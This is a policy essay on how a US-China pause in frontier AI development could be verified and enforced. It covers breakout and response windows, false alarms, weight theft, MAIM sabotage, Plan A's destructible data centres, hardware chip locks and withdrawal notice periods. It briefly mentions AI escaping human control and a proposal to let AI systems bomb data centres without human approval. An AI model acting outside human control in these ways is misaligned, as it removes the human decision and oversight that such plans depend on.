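If cheating is rare, even a fairly accurate monitoring system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a rival has a 10% chance of cheating in a given year, and monitoring catches 32% of cheaters but wrongly accuses 5% of honest countries. In 100 such years, it would produce about three true findings and between four and five false ones. A government that restarted after every finding would be wrong more than half the time, and each mistake would start the race the agreement was meant to prevent.

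False alarms also make cheating more tempting, because a country that complies may lose the benefits anyway. If there is a 10% chance that a false alarm starts a race even though both countries comply, and the chance of catching a real cheater stays the same, complying is worth 2.35 instead of 2.5. In Gan's formula, the shortest workable window then rises from 6.9 months to about 9.8, and the agreement fails at around month eight instead of month 18.9, even with an instant restart.

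Governments can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence, but waiting leaves them less time to respond. More evidence also may not settle the matter, as the dispute over Iran's interim agreement showed. A cheater could exploit the delay through the gradual "creep-out" Heinonen described, offering an innocent explanation each time it exceeds a limit.

A government could limit the damage by matching its response to the strength of the evidence. After a weak sign, it could recall staff and prepare its data centres without resuming development. It would lose little if the sign turned out to be false, and could restart faster if it was true. But the other side would see these preparations and might mistake them for the start of a defection, so both governments would need to know in advance what such preparations meant.

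### Secrets that inspection exposes

A country needs inspections to be sure that its rival is complying, but they can also make the rival less safe by revealing things the country did not know. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this helps explain why arms control is so rare. Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, so it leaves this problem out.

American officials faced the same trade-off over START. Extensive rights to inspect suspect sites would have helped the United States find hidden Soviet missiles. But as Scowcroft's paper pointed out, Soviet inspectors would have had the same rights, and some of them would have been spies. Washington wanted to keep them out of places such as CIA headquarters and the plant that built the B-2 stealth bomber. But any exemption it claimed would have applied to Moscow too, giving the Soviets another place to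 hide missiles. When the treaty went to the Senate for approval, the Select Committee on Intelligence assessed monitoring and counterintelligence together.

The conflict was even more direct for mobile missiles, which survive an attack because the enemy cannot find them. Measures that made them easier to count also made them easier to destroy. AI data centres are already hard to hide, but a complete list of where a country keeps its chips would still help an enemy attack them.

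For AI, leaked secrets could also shorten the response window. An inspector who re-runs a company's jobs might learn how it trains its models and take that knowledge home. Suppose such leaks cut a six-month lead by two months. In Gan's simpler formula, the follower's catch-up time would fall from 12 months to less than ten. The leader would have better detection but more than two months less to respond.

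Some verification methods reveal much less than others. Inspectors can check that connections between chips are slow without seeing any code, and a chip can report its general location without revealing what it is doing. Re-running jobs exposes far more unless it is done in a facility that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart think would be difficult to build. Harack and colleagues treat the trade-off between verification and secrecy as the central political challenge for some AI agreements, particularly those that cover military or intelligence uses.

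Scher and Thiergart emphasise that more access for inspectors can often substitute for verification technology that is not ready. Two governments that wanted an agreement soon could therefore have one, but they would have to let human inspectors see more than would be necessary a few years later.

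## Where the nuclear comparison fails

Some of the reasoning behind the Iran deal applies to AI. Bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, and frontier models need advanced chips, all of which are scarce and hard to make. A few companies control the supply of chips. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), writes that American companies such as Nvidia produce most advanced AI compute, working with TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands. China may make a larger share in future, but chip factories are so expensive that other governments should still be able to observe them. An AI agreement could also aim, as the Iran deal's limits did, to give other governments time to respond.

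But AI also differs from uranium in ways that make breakout time harder to estimate and easier to lose.

### AI has no significant quantity

The IAEA can estimate roughly how much uranium a bomb requires, but nobody can say how much computing power, or what test score, would let one country dominate another. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong.

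Experts also disagree about whether any lead would be decisive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. A country with "subnuclear dominance" might have cyberweapons or drones that no rival could match, but its rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A country with a "strategic monopoly" could also escape that retaliation by finding its rivals' submarines and mobile launchers or shooting down their missiles.

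In the Perry World House volume, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work, would give any country such a monopoly. A threatened state would have many ways to keep its nuclear deterrent, including smuggling weapons into the attacker's cities in advance. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, which might not always work.

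Nuclear retaliation matters because it makes striking first unattractive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this in a formula for the smallest prize that would justify a nuclear first strike:

V* = (I + (1 − π)·D) / π

I is the cost of attacking, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance that the attack destroys the enemy's weapons. Suppose retaliation does 100 times as much damage as the attack costs. With a 90% chance of success, attacking is worthwhile only if the prize is worth about 12 times the cost of the attack. With a 10% chance, the prize must be worth 910 times the cost. The paper argues that an AGI race has no such deterrent, because the winner would dominate in every field. But if Fearon is right, the loser's nuclear weapons would still provide one.

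Fearon's argument is persuasive about conquest, but it doesn't cover every danger. For example, nuclear weapons would not stop a rival's AI from escaping human control. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) also warn against judging by today's gap of a few months, since a country that fully automated AI research might quickly turn a small lead into an overwhelming one.

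Whether a breakout succeeds can depend on how a decisive lead is defined. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, the follower overtakes the halted leader after a year but still loses the race to the final milestone. The breakout therefore succeeds if overtaking is decisive, but not if only the final milestone counts.

The problem is worse between equals. If two countries pause at the same level, a cheat is ahead as soon as it makes any progress, so catch-up time is zero. Monitoring can deter cheating only if a small lead is harmless. Gan therefore assumes that a lead becomes decisive once it equals Δ months of full-speed progress. If the cheating starts d months into the pause, the time available to respond is

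τ = (1/γ) · ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) · e^(−γd)]

where γ is again the monthly growth rate of research capacity. The table gives the results with an instant restart and Gan's main monitoring cost.

| Lead that is decisive | Window at the start | Window after 12 months | Window after 24 months | Agreement works until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.0 months | 3.3 months | 1.7 months | never works |
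| 9 months | 9.0 months | 5.1 months | 2.7 months | month 5.7 |
| 12 months | 12.0 months | 7.0 months | 3.9 months | month 12.4 |
| 18 months | 18.0 months | 11.2 months | 6.5 months | month 22.8 |

No evidence shows which row is closest to the truth, so it is unclear whether equal powers could sustain such a pause.

One could answer that the significant quantity is also a convention, and that specialists have argued over whether a smaller amount would be enough for a weapon. Governments could likewise agree on a line for AI without settling what is decisive. But such agreement can be difficult. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) observes that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The two sides never agreed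 on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

An agreed line for AI would at least show when a country had broken the rules. But the other countries could not tell from it how much time they had left, so they would need a much larger safety margin than nuclear negotiators used.

### AI progress speeds up the next step

A better AI model can help build its successor. Enriching uranium also gets easier near the end, but enriched uranium doesn't make centrifuges spin faster.

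By Gan's equations, the first quarter of the capability gain that follows the Automated Coder takes 11 months at full speed. The second quarter takes about four months, the third about two, and the fourth about one. By the end, research is 28 times as fast as at the start, because better models make it ten times as fast and a larger chip stock multiplies that by 2.8.

Mistakes about a country's progress therefore become more serious as AI improves. If both countries halted a quarter of the way through, the leading country would need seven months to finish if it cheated at once. If they halted halfway through, it would need three. An inspector who mistook the halfway point for the quarter point would overestimate the time available by four months.

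David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that fully automated research might produce superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years in most projections. There is little evidence yet for either estimate.

Negotiators could deal with acceleration by stopping AI development early. The Iran deal capped enrichment far below weapons grade, and an AI agreement could likewise set its limit according to how long it would take to get from there to real danger. But an early halt would forgo more capable AI, which may help with safety research. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would begin the pause in 2035, when AI had reached the level of top human experts. In Gan's model, a country that broke out from that level would start with research ten times as productive as at the Automated Coder stage, even with the same chips.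 Waiting for AI that can help more with safety research would therefore leave less time to respond to a breakout.

### Both countries already have the chips

When Iran signed the 2015 deal, it had no weapons-grade uranium, and it gave up nearly all of its low-enriched stock. The United States and China already have millions of AI chips that earn money, so removing or idling them would be far more expensive than removing Iran's uranium.

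Low-enriched uranium has commercial uses too, and inspectors have monitored nuclear power industries for decades. But a country has to enrich reactor fuel further before using it in a bomb, while a chip that serves customers can start training a model without any physical change. Brundage thinks external signals alone are unlikely to reveal whether a country is using its chips for authorised work. A country can also rent data centres abroad, which hides who controls the computing power.

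Brundage suggests accounting for how the chips are used. A chip can do only so many calculations per second, so if its owner can prove what it did for most of the day, little capacity remains for secret work. The unexplained capacity is called "dark compute". If inspectors could account for 99% of the work done by China's 5 million H100-equivalents, the dark compute would equal 50,000 H100s, more than half the capacity of the Horinger campus. To bring it below 10,000, they would have to account for more than 99.8%.

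This is a sensible method, but it depends on workload checks that are still years away.

### A theft can remove months at once

The Soviet Union needed four years to build an atomic bomb, even with stolen plans for the American one. A thief who copies an AI model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, has the finished product. The theft may also go unnoticed, because the owner still has the original weights, whereas stolen uranium would be missing from the stock.

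Gan's simpler formula can show how a theft would affect a leader with a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time. The catch-up time would drop to 8.2 months if the theft closed half the gap, and to 2.5 months if it closed 90%. With 2.5 months left, a leader that needed two months to restart would have about two weeks to detect the defection and decide. If it didn't know about the theft, it would still think it had ten months.

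Deterrence against theft is weak. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a clear American strategy a significant gap and recommends committing to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if another state steals model weights. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to copy or steal AGI if China builds it first. A government that sees theft as a fallback may be reluctant to agree to a ban.

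Copying also makes a lead less valuable, since a country that falls behind might catch up by stealing the leader's model. Rendall and colleagues report the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. The thief also needs chips to run and improve the model. So theft is more likely to leave both countries with dangerous models and no time to respond than to make one permanently dominant. Brundage sees some room for agreement on minimum security for the most capable projects, because neither government wants terrorists or smaller states to have the models.

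### No stronger power to enforce the rules

The Iran deal restricted one weaker state, which stronger states monitored and could punish. Iran did not inspect American enrichment plants in return. In a pause between the United States and China, each would have to inspect the other, and neither could call on a more powerful state to enforce the terms.

In Gan's game, the only punishment for cheating is a return to the race, so a cheater who is caught is little worse off than if there had been no agreement.

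Brundage proposes a range of penalties short of a race, each with a clearly specified trigger. Other countries could cut off chips and cloud computing, then add tariffs, financial restrictions or a full embargo. In extreme cases, a coalition could threaten force. Adding a penalty to Gan's formula shows how much this could help. If sanctions cost a caught cheat 0.5, half of what it gets from a race, then

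ξ = ln((2.2 + 0.5) / (1.5 + 0.5)) = 0.30

compared with 0.38 without the penalty. The shortest workable window falls from 6.9 months to 5.4, and the agreement lasts until about month 25 instead of month 18.9.

That calculation assumes that governments would impose the sanctions, that doing so would cost them nothing, and that they still have something to withhold. The United States already restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, so threatening to cut off sales would have little effect unless an agreement had first allowed some.

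The superpowers reached some nuclear agreements partly because they accepted that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. Daley argues that a country that expects AI to give it a lasting monopoly has no such reason for restraint. It may even refuse an agreement that requires only advance notice of large training runs, because surprise is part of its advantage.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

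Hendrycks and colleagues think states could restrain each other without a treaty by threatening to disable any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the standoff in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being attacked. A worried state would begin with espionage. If the project continued, the state could move to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and finally physical attacks on data centres.

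In their view, this is already the default, because large AI projects are easy to find and hard to protect. States could make it more stable by explaining in advance what would provoke them, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections, so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake.

Hendrycks and Khoja stress that MAIM works by preemption, while nuclear deterrence works by retaliation. A state is therefore safe if it can detect a rival's project and disable it before it produces something decisive. Catch-up time and restart time no longer matter, because the state prevents the breakout instead of recovering from it. It needs no lead in AI, no idle data centres and no research team in reserve, so even a country with a weak AI industry could take part.

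But prevention needs better information than recovery does. A leader that relies on recovery can wait until a rival has clearly started to cheat, while a state that relies on sabotage has to judge what an unfinished project might become, and a mistake could start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. By American estimates, the June 2025 strikes delayed the programme by about half a year, but inspectors could no longer check Iran's highly enriched uranium afterwards. An attack on a data centre could have a similar result. It would destroy the chips, but copies of the model could survive elsewhere, and the attacked country would probably expel any inspectors.

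The main criticism of MAIM is that states can't use it safely because they can't see clearly enough what their rivals are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress that comes from better algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A government might also see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence. If each side expects the other to attack, both have a reason to strike first.

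Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from racing to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that clear warnings and inspections would reduce them. Fear of a rival could indeed lead to sabotage without any doctrine, but a government that has publicly promised to attack certain projects is under more pressure to act on doubtful evidence.

MAIM may also fail to deter. The RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues argue that a state loses about as much by halting its own project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project against sabotage is expensive and would slow it down. Their reply is plausible, but it implies that MAIM would delay superintelligence more than prevent it. They hope only that MAIM will deter states for some years, until they can move to something easier to verify.

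Finally, MAIM requires AI projects to stay vulnerable. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, note that security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see and sabotage the work. They rate the risk of war in this scenario as high. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, adds that better defences against covert sabotage would leave only missile strikes, a dangerously unstable situation.

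This requirement conflicts with better model security. Such security gives a leader longer to recover from a defection, but it also makes the leader's projects harder for the rival to observe and disable, so a government cannot fully rely on both strategies.

It is also unclear whether either country would carry out the threat. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

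### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer precedent than the Iran deal, because it limited breakout between equals. It restricted defences against nuclear missiles. Each superpower relied on its ability to retaliate, and a rival with a good national defence might have felt safe enough to strike first. The treaty allowed each side two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site.

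Negotiators worried that a country might prepare a national defence while appearing to comply, and then deploy it quickly. A factory could produce interceptors fairly quickly, and a country could store them out of sight. But a national defence also needed very large radars to track incoming warheads. These took years to build, and satellites could see the construction. The treaty therefore restricted radars as well as interceptors. New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of the country and face outwards, where they would be poorly placed to guide interceptors over the interior. The treaty's agreed statements also limited the power of most other large radars of the kind a defence would need.

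The Soviet Union tested this arrangement by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. American satellites spotted the unfinished radar in 1983. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space, but admitted six years later, in 1989, that it broke the treaty, and eventually dismantled it. The United States could wait that long because the radar was not operating, and one radar would not have made a national defence. An AI agreement with a response window of ten months would fail if a dispute lasted six years.

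Hendrycks and colleagues instead see the treaty as a way of keeping both sides vulnerable, and they suggest a similar understanding that neither country will fortify its data centres. Building a large data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, which would give the other country years of warning.

### What is slow to build in AI

To copy the radar limits, negotiators would need something that takes years to build, is hard to hide and is necessary for a breakout. The main candidates each fall short:

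| Item | Time to build | What its construction would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Large training run | about two months for DeepSeek-V3 | very little, unless inspectors can check the chips' work |
| Gigawatt data centre | 1 to 3.6 years | an increase in capacity, but not the use of existing sites |
| Underground data centre | 3 to 5 times as long as an ordinary one | an attempt to protect a project from attack |
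| Advanced chip factory | several years | future growth in the chip stock |

Chip factories are the closest match to the radars. Both are large, expensive and slow to build, and a limit on chip factories would help keep the response window from shrinking during a pause.

In 1972 neither superpower had a national missile defence, so either would still have had to complete the slowest part of a breakout. The United States and China already have enough chips and data centres to resume frontier development. A limit on new factories would give no warning if either country used what it already had. It would also affect them differently, because the United States can already buy the best chips from its partners, while China would be giving up the chance to make its own.

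## Agreement terms meant to keep restraint reversible

Both countries already own the chips and data centres they need, so an AI agreement cannot rely on slow construction to give warning. Negotiators would have to create the delay by limiting models, chips or research. But almost any limit that slows a defector also slows the country that has to respond. Negotiators should therefore judge a proposal by its effect on both the defector's breakout time and the other side's recovery.

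### A limit set by breakout time

A proposal published in September 2026, ahead of a planned summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, would permit AI only up to the level from which a skilled, well-funded team would still need two to three years to reach dangerous AI. "Dangerous" here means able to improve itself without human help, or able to help someone carry out a biological attack. Most proposed limits instead set a maximum capability or amount of training.

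The breakout margin is modeled on the Iran deal's but is two to three times as long, to allow for error. If negotiators aim for three years and overestimate the breakout time by a factor of three, governments still have a year to react, compared with four months if the target were one year.

The authorities could maintain the margin by cutting the number of chips any one organisation may hold, or by ordering companies to delete the weights of their strongest models, so that any breakout would start from a weaker model. For example, a pause that permits GPT-6 might have the same breakout time as one that permits only Anthropic's older Fable 5.0 but twice as many chips. If someone leaked a more efficient training method or released a model above the limit, the authorities would tighten the rules to compensate.

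A margin of two to three years would be hard to reach. The proposal assumes that fully self-improving AI is only one to two years away at the current pace, so it suggests deleting GPT-6 and Anthropic's newest models. But deletion cannot push anyone back further than the best open-weight models, which are six to eight months behind by its estimate. Even if deletion added all of those months, breakout time would be 18 to 32 months. To stretch 18 months to three years, negotiators would have to halve the speed of research, which under the square-root rule means removing three-quarters of the chips.

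Deletion would probably gain less time than this. A developer that still had its code, data and staff could train the model again, and DeepSeek needed less than two months for the main training run of V3. Chip limits would slow retraining, but they would not help much against a government that had kept a secret copy of the weights, which fit on a few disks. Inspectors could never prove that no copy existed, and that government would start ahead of everyone who had complied.

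The United States would also lose most of its lead, since the best closed models are American and the best open ones are Chinese. The two countries would start with almost equal AI capabilities, so a defector would be ahead as soon as it made progress. Only the defector's remaining distance from dangerous AI would then protect the other side. The proposal is right to focus on that distance, but nobody can yet measure it well enough to confirm a three-year margin.

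### Low limits for everyone

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues depends less on such an estimate because its limits are so low. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²², but people could keep using existing models. Training DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit.

Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored site. As a rough calculation, if an H100 does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two weeks to reach the amount of training computation that requires approval, and about four years to reach the banned amount. A small unmonitored cluster would therefore be little threat unless training methods improved, which is one reason the draft also restricts research.

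Large hidden clusters would be much more dangerous. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that China could hide about 250,000 H100-equivalents today. At the same speed, those chips could in principle complete a run 100 times the legal maximum in nine days. A training cap can't be enforced on chips that inspectors never find, so the draft's protection against covert defection depends on finding them and on stopping research.

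The draft works better against open withdrawal. A country that left would have to take its chips back from the inspectors and rebuild its research teams. The other members would be just as slow to restart. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its technological lead.

They would have a coalition led by the United States and China answer a violation with sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt the offending project, so the response does not rely on a restart. Each month added to the breakout time would give this pressure another month to work, even if nobody could restart quickly.

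This plan is convincing if a smaller country cheats, but much less so if the United States or China does, because no stronger power could force either to stop. Scher and colleagues defend the sacrifices their agreement requires by arguing that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. That is a good reason to accept large sacrifices, but it does not explain how the coalition would restrain one of its own leaders.

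Scher and colleagues also want the coalition to include as many countries as possible, because those outside it could catch up. They estimate that an American pause might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement would probably last a couple of years before the next country caught up.

### Plan A and the destruction of data centres

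Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach to chips. The AI Futures Project released it in July 2026 as a way to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Countries would keep building data centres but put the new ones where a rival could easily destroy them. American data centres would go in Mongolia, next to China, and Chinese ones in Canada. Their chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending encrypted permission.

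If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own data centres as it pulled out, so that the other could not seize them. Both would then rely on agreed reserves. Forethought reports that these reserves would match the division of compute before the deal, when the United States had 80% and China had 8%. By 2040, the plan would have moved their overall shares to 35% and 20%. A collapse would therefore raise the American advantage from less than two to one back to ten to one.

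If the destruction works, a defector would have only about as many chips as before the deal, though it could use all the methods published since. If the destruction fails, the defector could advance extremely fast. Compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would let AI improve itself about five times as fast. The square-root rule gives a factor of about three. The table shows how long a year's worth of progress would take with the larger chip stock.

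| Deal fails in | Growth in compute | AI Futures Project's estimate | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100-fold | 2 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | less than a day | 4 days |

Even the slower estimates leave little time to respond, and Forethought doubts that governments could detect a violation and destroy the data centres quickly enough. A defector might copy its models and methods to another site before the attack, or disable the shutdown system and send troops to defend the buildings. Banning a country's armed forces from the area around its own data centres would help. But if Europe also developed frontier AI, China might be able to reach some European data centres that the United States could not, and the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

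Its greatest doubt is whether the betrayed country would carry out the destruction. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would lose its own in return. Both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, because a defector could otherwise use them to rebuild quickly. The United States might still have copies of its best models, and would have a larger share of the remaining chips than before. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks might, under Plan A, stop a country from enforcing the deal.

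Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could destroy much of both economies before anyone checked the evidence.

How much these doubts matter depends on how dangerous an ordinary race would be. If a race would almost certainly kill everyone, a failed deal that made it faster would do little extra harm. If the risk were only 10%, such a deal could be much worse than no deal.

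Forethought leans towards the reverse plan, at least at first, in which countries would stop adding chips and allow slow progress through better software. Better software is more likely than extra chips to reach covert programmes, but a government can add chips later if this approach goes badly. A government that starts with Plan A would have to destroy valuable data centres and factories to change course. This is a strong argument for limiting chips first in an agreement meant to stay reversible.

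### Plan A's chances and its politics

The AI Futures Project's members put the chance of a breakdown within ten years at about 50%, and the chance of a successful covert project at about 20%. A 50% chance over ten years equals a constant risk of about 7% a year. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* gives the chance of breakdown as 48% and notes that individual authors see only a 3% to 15% chance of Plan A happening. These figures imply a chance of about 2% to 8% that countries adopt the plan and keep it working for ten years.

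One person who helped write the plan still thinks it offers the best prospects. Their personal estimate is a 95% chance of a great future if countries carry out a ten-year version well, compared with 50% under a simple cap on compute that makes no exception for safety research, and 20% without a slowdown.

The plan's openness also affects breakout time. The authors want outsiders to see how companies train their models, so that regulators and independent researchers can judge the risks. But covert programmes could use the same information. The same author estimated the trade-off for three levels of openness:

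| Rule | Capability progress that covert projects could use | Safety-relevant information that reaches the public |
|---|---|---|
| Publish almost all training code and methods | 38% | 90% |
| Let isolated auditors release agreed findings | 24% | 40% |
| Keep auditors isolated, with almost no communication | 7% | 0% |

Publishing methods would also help China catch up openly. Forethought warns that the plan would bring China close to the United States in chips and algorithms, so China would be in a much stronger position if a race resumed with the data centres intact.

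Friedman sees this as the reason the two governments might never agree. Washington would be most likely to reject the terms that would attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up. If the deal preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. The exposed data centres could also make a crisis more dangerous, because a government that expected to lose them might act first.

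Friedman would start with smaller steps, such as notifications, limited access to declared civilian data centres and crisis hotlines. Concessions would be reversible, and countries would have to give notice before withdrawing. These steps would do little to lengthen anyone's breakout time, but neither country would lose much if they failed.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach the point of destruction. In a 2031 episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree on a ban. The essay doubts that either government would put its economy at a rival's mercy on those terms.

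One of Plan A's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would accept a better procedure if someone proposed one. The author also argued that research transparency and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation even without more rules. That may be true while the deal holds, but with such large chip stocks, a dispute that ended it could leave both countries in more danger than they are now.

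The critic later pointed out that radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. A government could exploit that uncertainty. For example, if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by starting the destruction for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Hardware that enforces the rules

Governments could also build an agreement into AI chips. *Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small security processor attached to each chip inside a tamper-resistant case. In a verification agreement, the processor would only prove what the chip had been doing. In a ruleset agreement, it would also block forbidden work, and governments could change the rules only if all or most of them signed the update.

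A ruleset would make open withdrawal slow, because a country that wanted to leave would have to manufacture new chips without the locks. It could also make chips harder to hide, because the system could refuse to renew the operating licences of chips that a government reported as lost.

Aarne and Petrie nevertheless think a verification agreement would probably be more stable, precisely because countries can leave it easily. If one country catches the other cheating, it can immediately start using all its chips. Under a ruleset, a country that had secretly found a way around the locks could use its chips freely while its rival's were still locked. The rival would have to find its own way around the locks, which would give the cheating country longer to build a lead.

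A simple model shows how this affects the temptation to cheat. Aarne and Petrie set the value of a working agreement at 1. U is the value of winning a race, p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and q is the chance that the first country to defect wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing is worth nothing, and neither is a catastrophe. Cheating does not pay as long as

U · (1 − p) · q < 1

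If U is 1.5 and p is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as q is below 0.74. If a verification agreement let the other side respond so quickly that q was only 0.5, cheating would be worth 0.68, less than the 1 from complying. If a ruleset raised q to 0.8, cheating would be worth 1.08, more than complying.

The result is sensitive to the assumed values. If winning were worth 2 instead of 1.5, q would have to stay below 0.56. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that surviving under a rival's dominance is probably better than a catastrophe. If surviving that way were worth 0.5, the limit in the first example would fall from 0.74 to 0.61. The model is more useful for showing why a quick response deters cheating than for predicting whether a particular agreement would last.

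Easy exit carries a serious risk. A verification agreement leaves each country with a large stock of unlocked chips, so its collapse could start a very fast race. Aarne and Petrie note that this danger might discourage cheating, but would make things worse if someone cheated anyway. They also accept that a ruleset would be more stable if a country could gain a decisive advantage within hours, before anyone could respond.

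Aarne and Petrie considered that implausible in 2025. But with the chip stocks projected in Plan A for 2040, a year of progress might take less than a day. Easy exit is therefore safer when the total number of chips is small.

The case against rulesets also depends on how easily a country could break the locks in secret. If inspectors thoroughly tested one in every 1,000 new devices, they would have a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 tampered devices and would almost certainly detect a batch of 10,000. But a software flaw might unlock many chips at once without leaving physical signs.

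In one version of the system, the chips revert to a more restrictive set of rules unless governments renew the current ones. A betrayed country could withhold renewal to block every chip whose lock still worked, but it could not unlock its own chips. The rules would therefore need a separate way to release honest countries' chips after a proven violation, and that release would become a target for cheating.

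### Notice periods and end dates

Finke recommends that an agreement last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members failed to agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after giving four months' notice. The notice period is meant to let members stay ahead if an outsider starts building a frontier data centre.

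Four months' notice is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 international agreements. START required six months' notice, its successor New START three months, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 two years.

A notice period in an agreement between the United States and China could remove the advantage of moving first. If China announced its withdrawal and waited four months before resuming, the United States could decide to leave too and use the same time to prepare. If the United States needed two months to restart, it could be ready when the notice expired, as long as it decided within the first two months.

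The notice would also lengthen the response window. Two years into a pause, the follower in Gan's simulation needs 5.7 months to catch up. With four months' notice, it would catch up 9.7 months after its announcement. A leader that needed two months to restart would have 7.7 months to decide instead of 3.7.

This works only if the departing country waits. Finke assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, but reputation might not be enough if the departing country expected AI to give it a decisive advantage. A covert defector would give no notice, and a non-member would not have to. Chip locks could make a departing country wait, unless it had broken them. If every member's chips unlocked on the same day, withdrawing openly would give no head start.

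Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier, partly because past withdrawals have caused disputes. But without a legal way to leave, a country that changed its mind would have more reason to cheat in secret.

A fixed end date has a related weakness, because companies that expect the agreement to lapse can hire staff and prepare training runs in advance. Everyone would restart at about the same time, which is fair, but with all the chips they had added during the pause. Finke suggests the agreement might need extra limits to prevent this.

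### Matched safety research

An agreement can also last longer if complying with it becomes more valuable. Gan considers a rule that requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, this rule reduces the risk of catastrophe from 2.3% to 1.6%. The rule applies only while both countries comply, so a country that defects loses the benefit.

The game described earlier assumes a higher risk of 10% when both countries pause. A 32% cut lowers that risk to 6.8% and raises the payoff for cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, and both countries become willing to pay more for monitoring. The shortest workable response window falls from 6.89 months to 5.44, and the agreement works until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. With a two-month restart, it would work until about month 17 instead of month 10.9.

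This rule lets the agreement survive with a shorter window, but it does not change the defector's breakout time or the other side's restart time. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises monitoring costs by more than about 27%.

That could easily happen, because inspectors may struggle to tell safety research from capability research. Gan also assumes that safety research adds nothing to capabilities, whereas the AI Futures Project expects some spillover. If the spillover were large, both countries would keep advancing their AI capabilities during the pause. Even if it were small, the work would keep their research teams in practice, which would help both a country that defected and the one that had to respond.

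### A slow restart or a fast one

An agreement can make restarting AI development slower or faster for everyone. Deleting models, banning research and locking chips all slow it down. Verification without chip locks makes it faster, especially if countries keep their research teams together.

In principle, both approaches can give the same response window. In a hypothetical example, the honest country has six months under either agreement to detect a breakout and decide to restart. If the defector secretly keeps some of what it promised to give up, such as model weights or a research team, it saves 12 months under the slow agreement but only one month under the fast agreement, which required it to give up much less.

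| | Slow restart | Fast restart |
|---|---|---|
| Defector's breakout time if it gave up everything it promised | 24 months | 8 months |
| Honest country's restart time | 18 months | 2 months |
| Response window | 6 months | 6 months |
| Defector's breakout time if it cheated beforehand | 12 months | 7 months |
| Response window after that cheating | none | 5 months |

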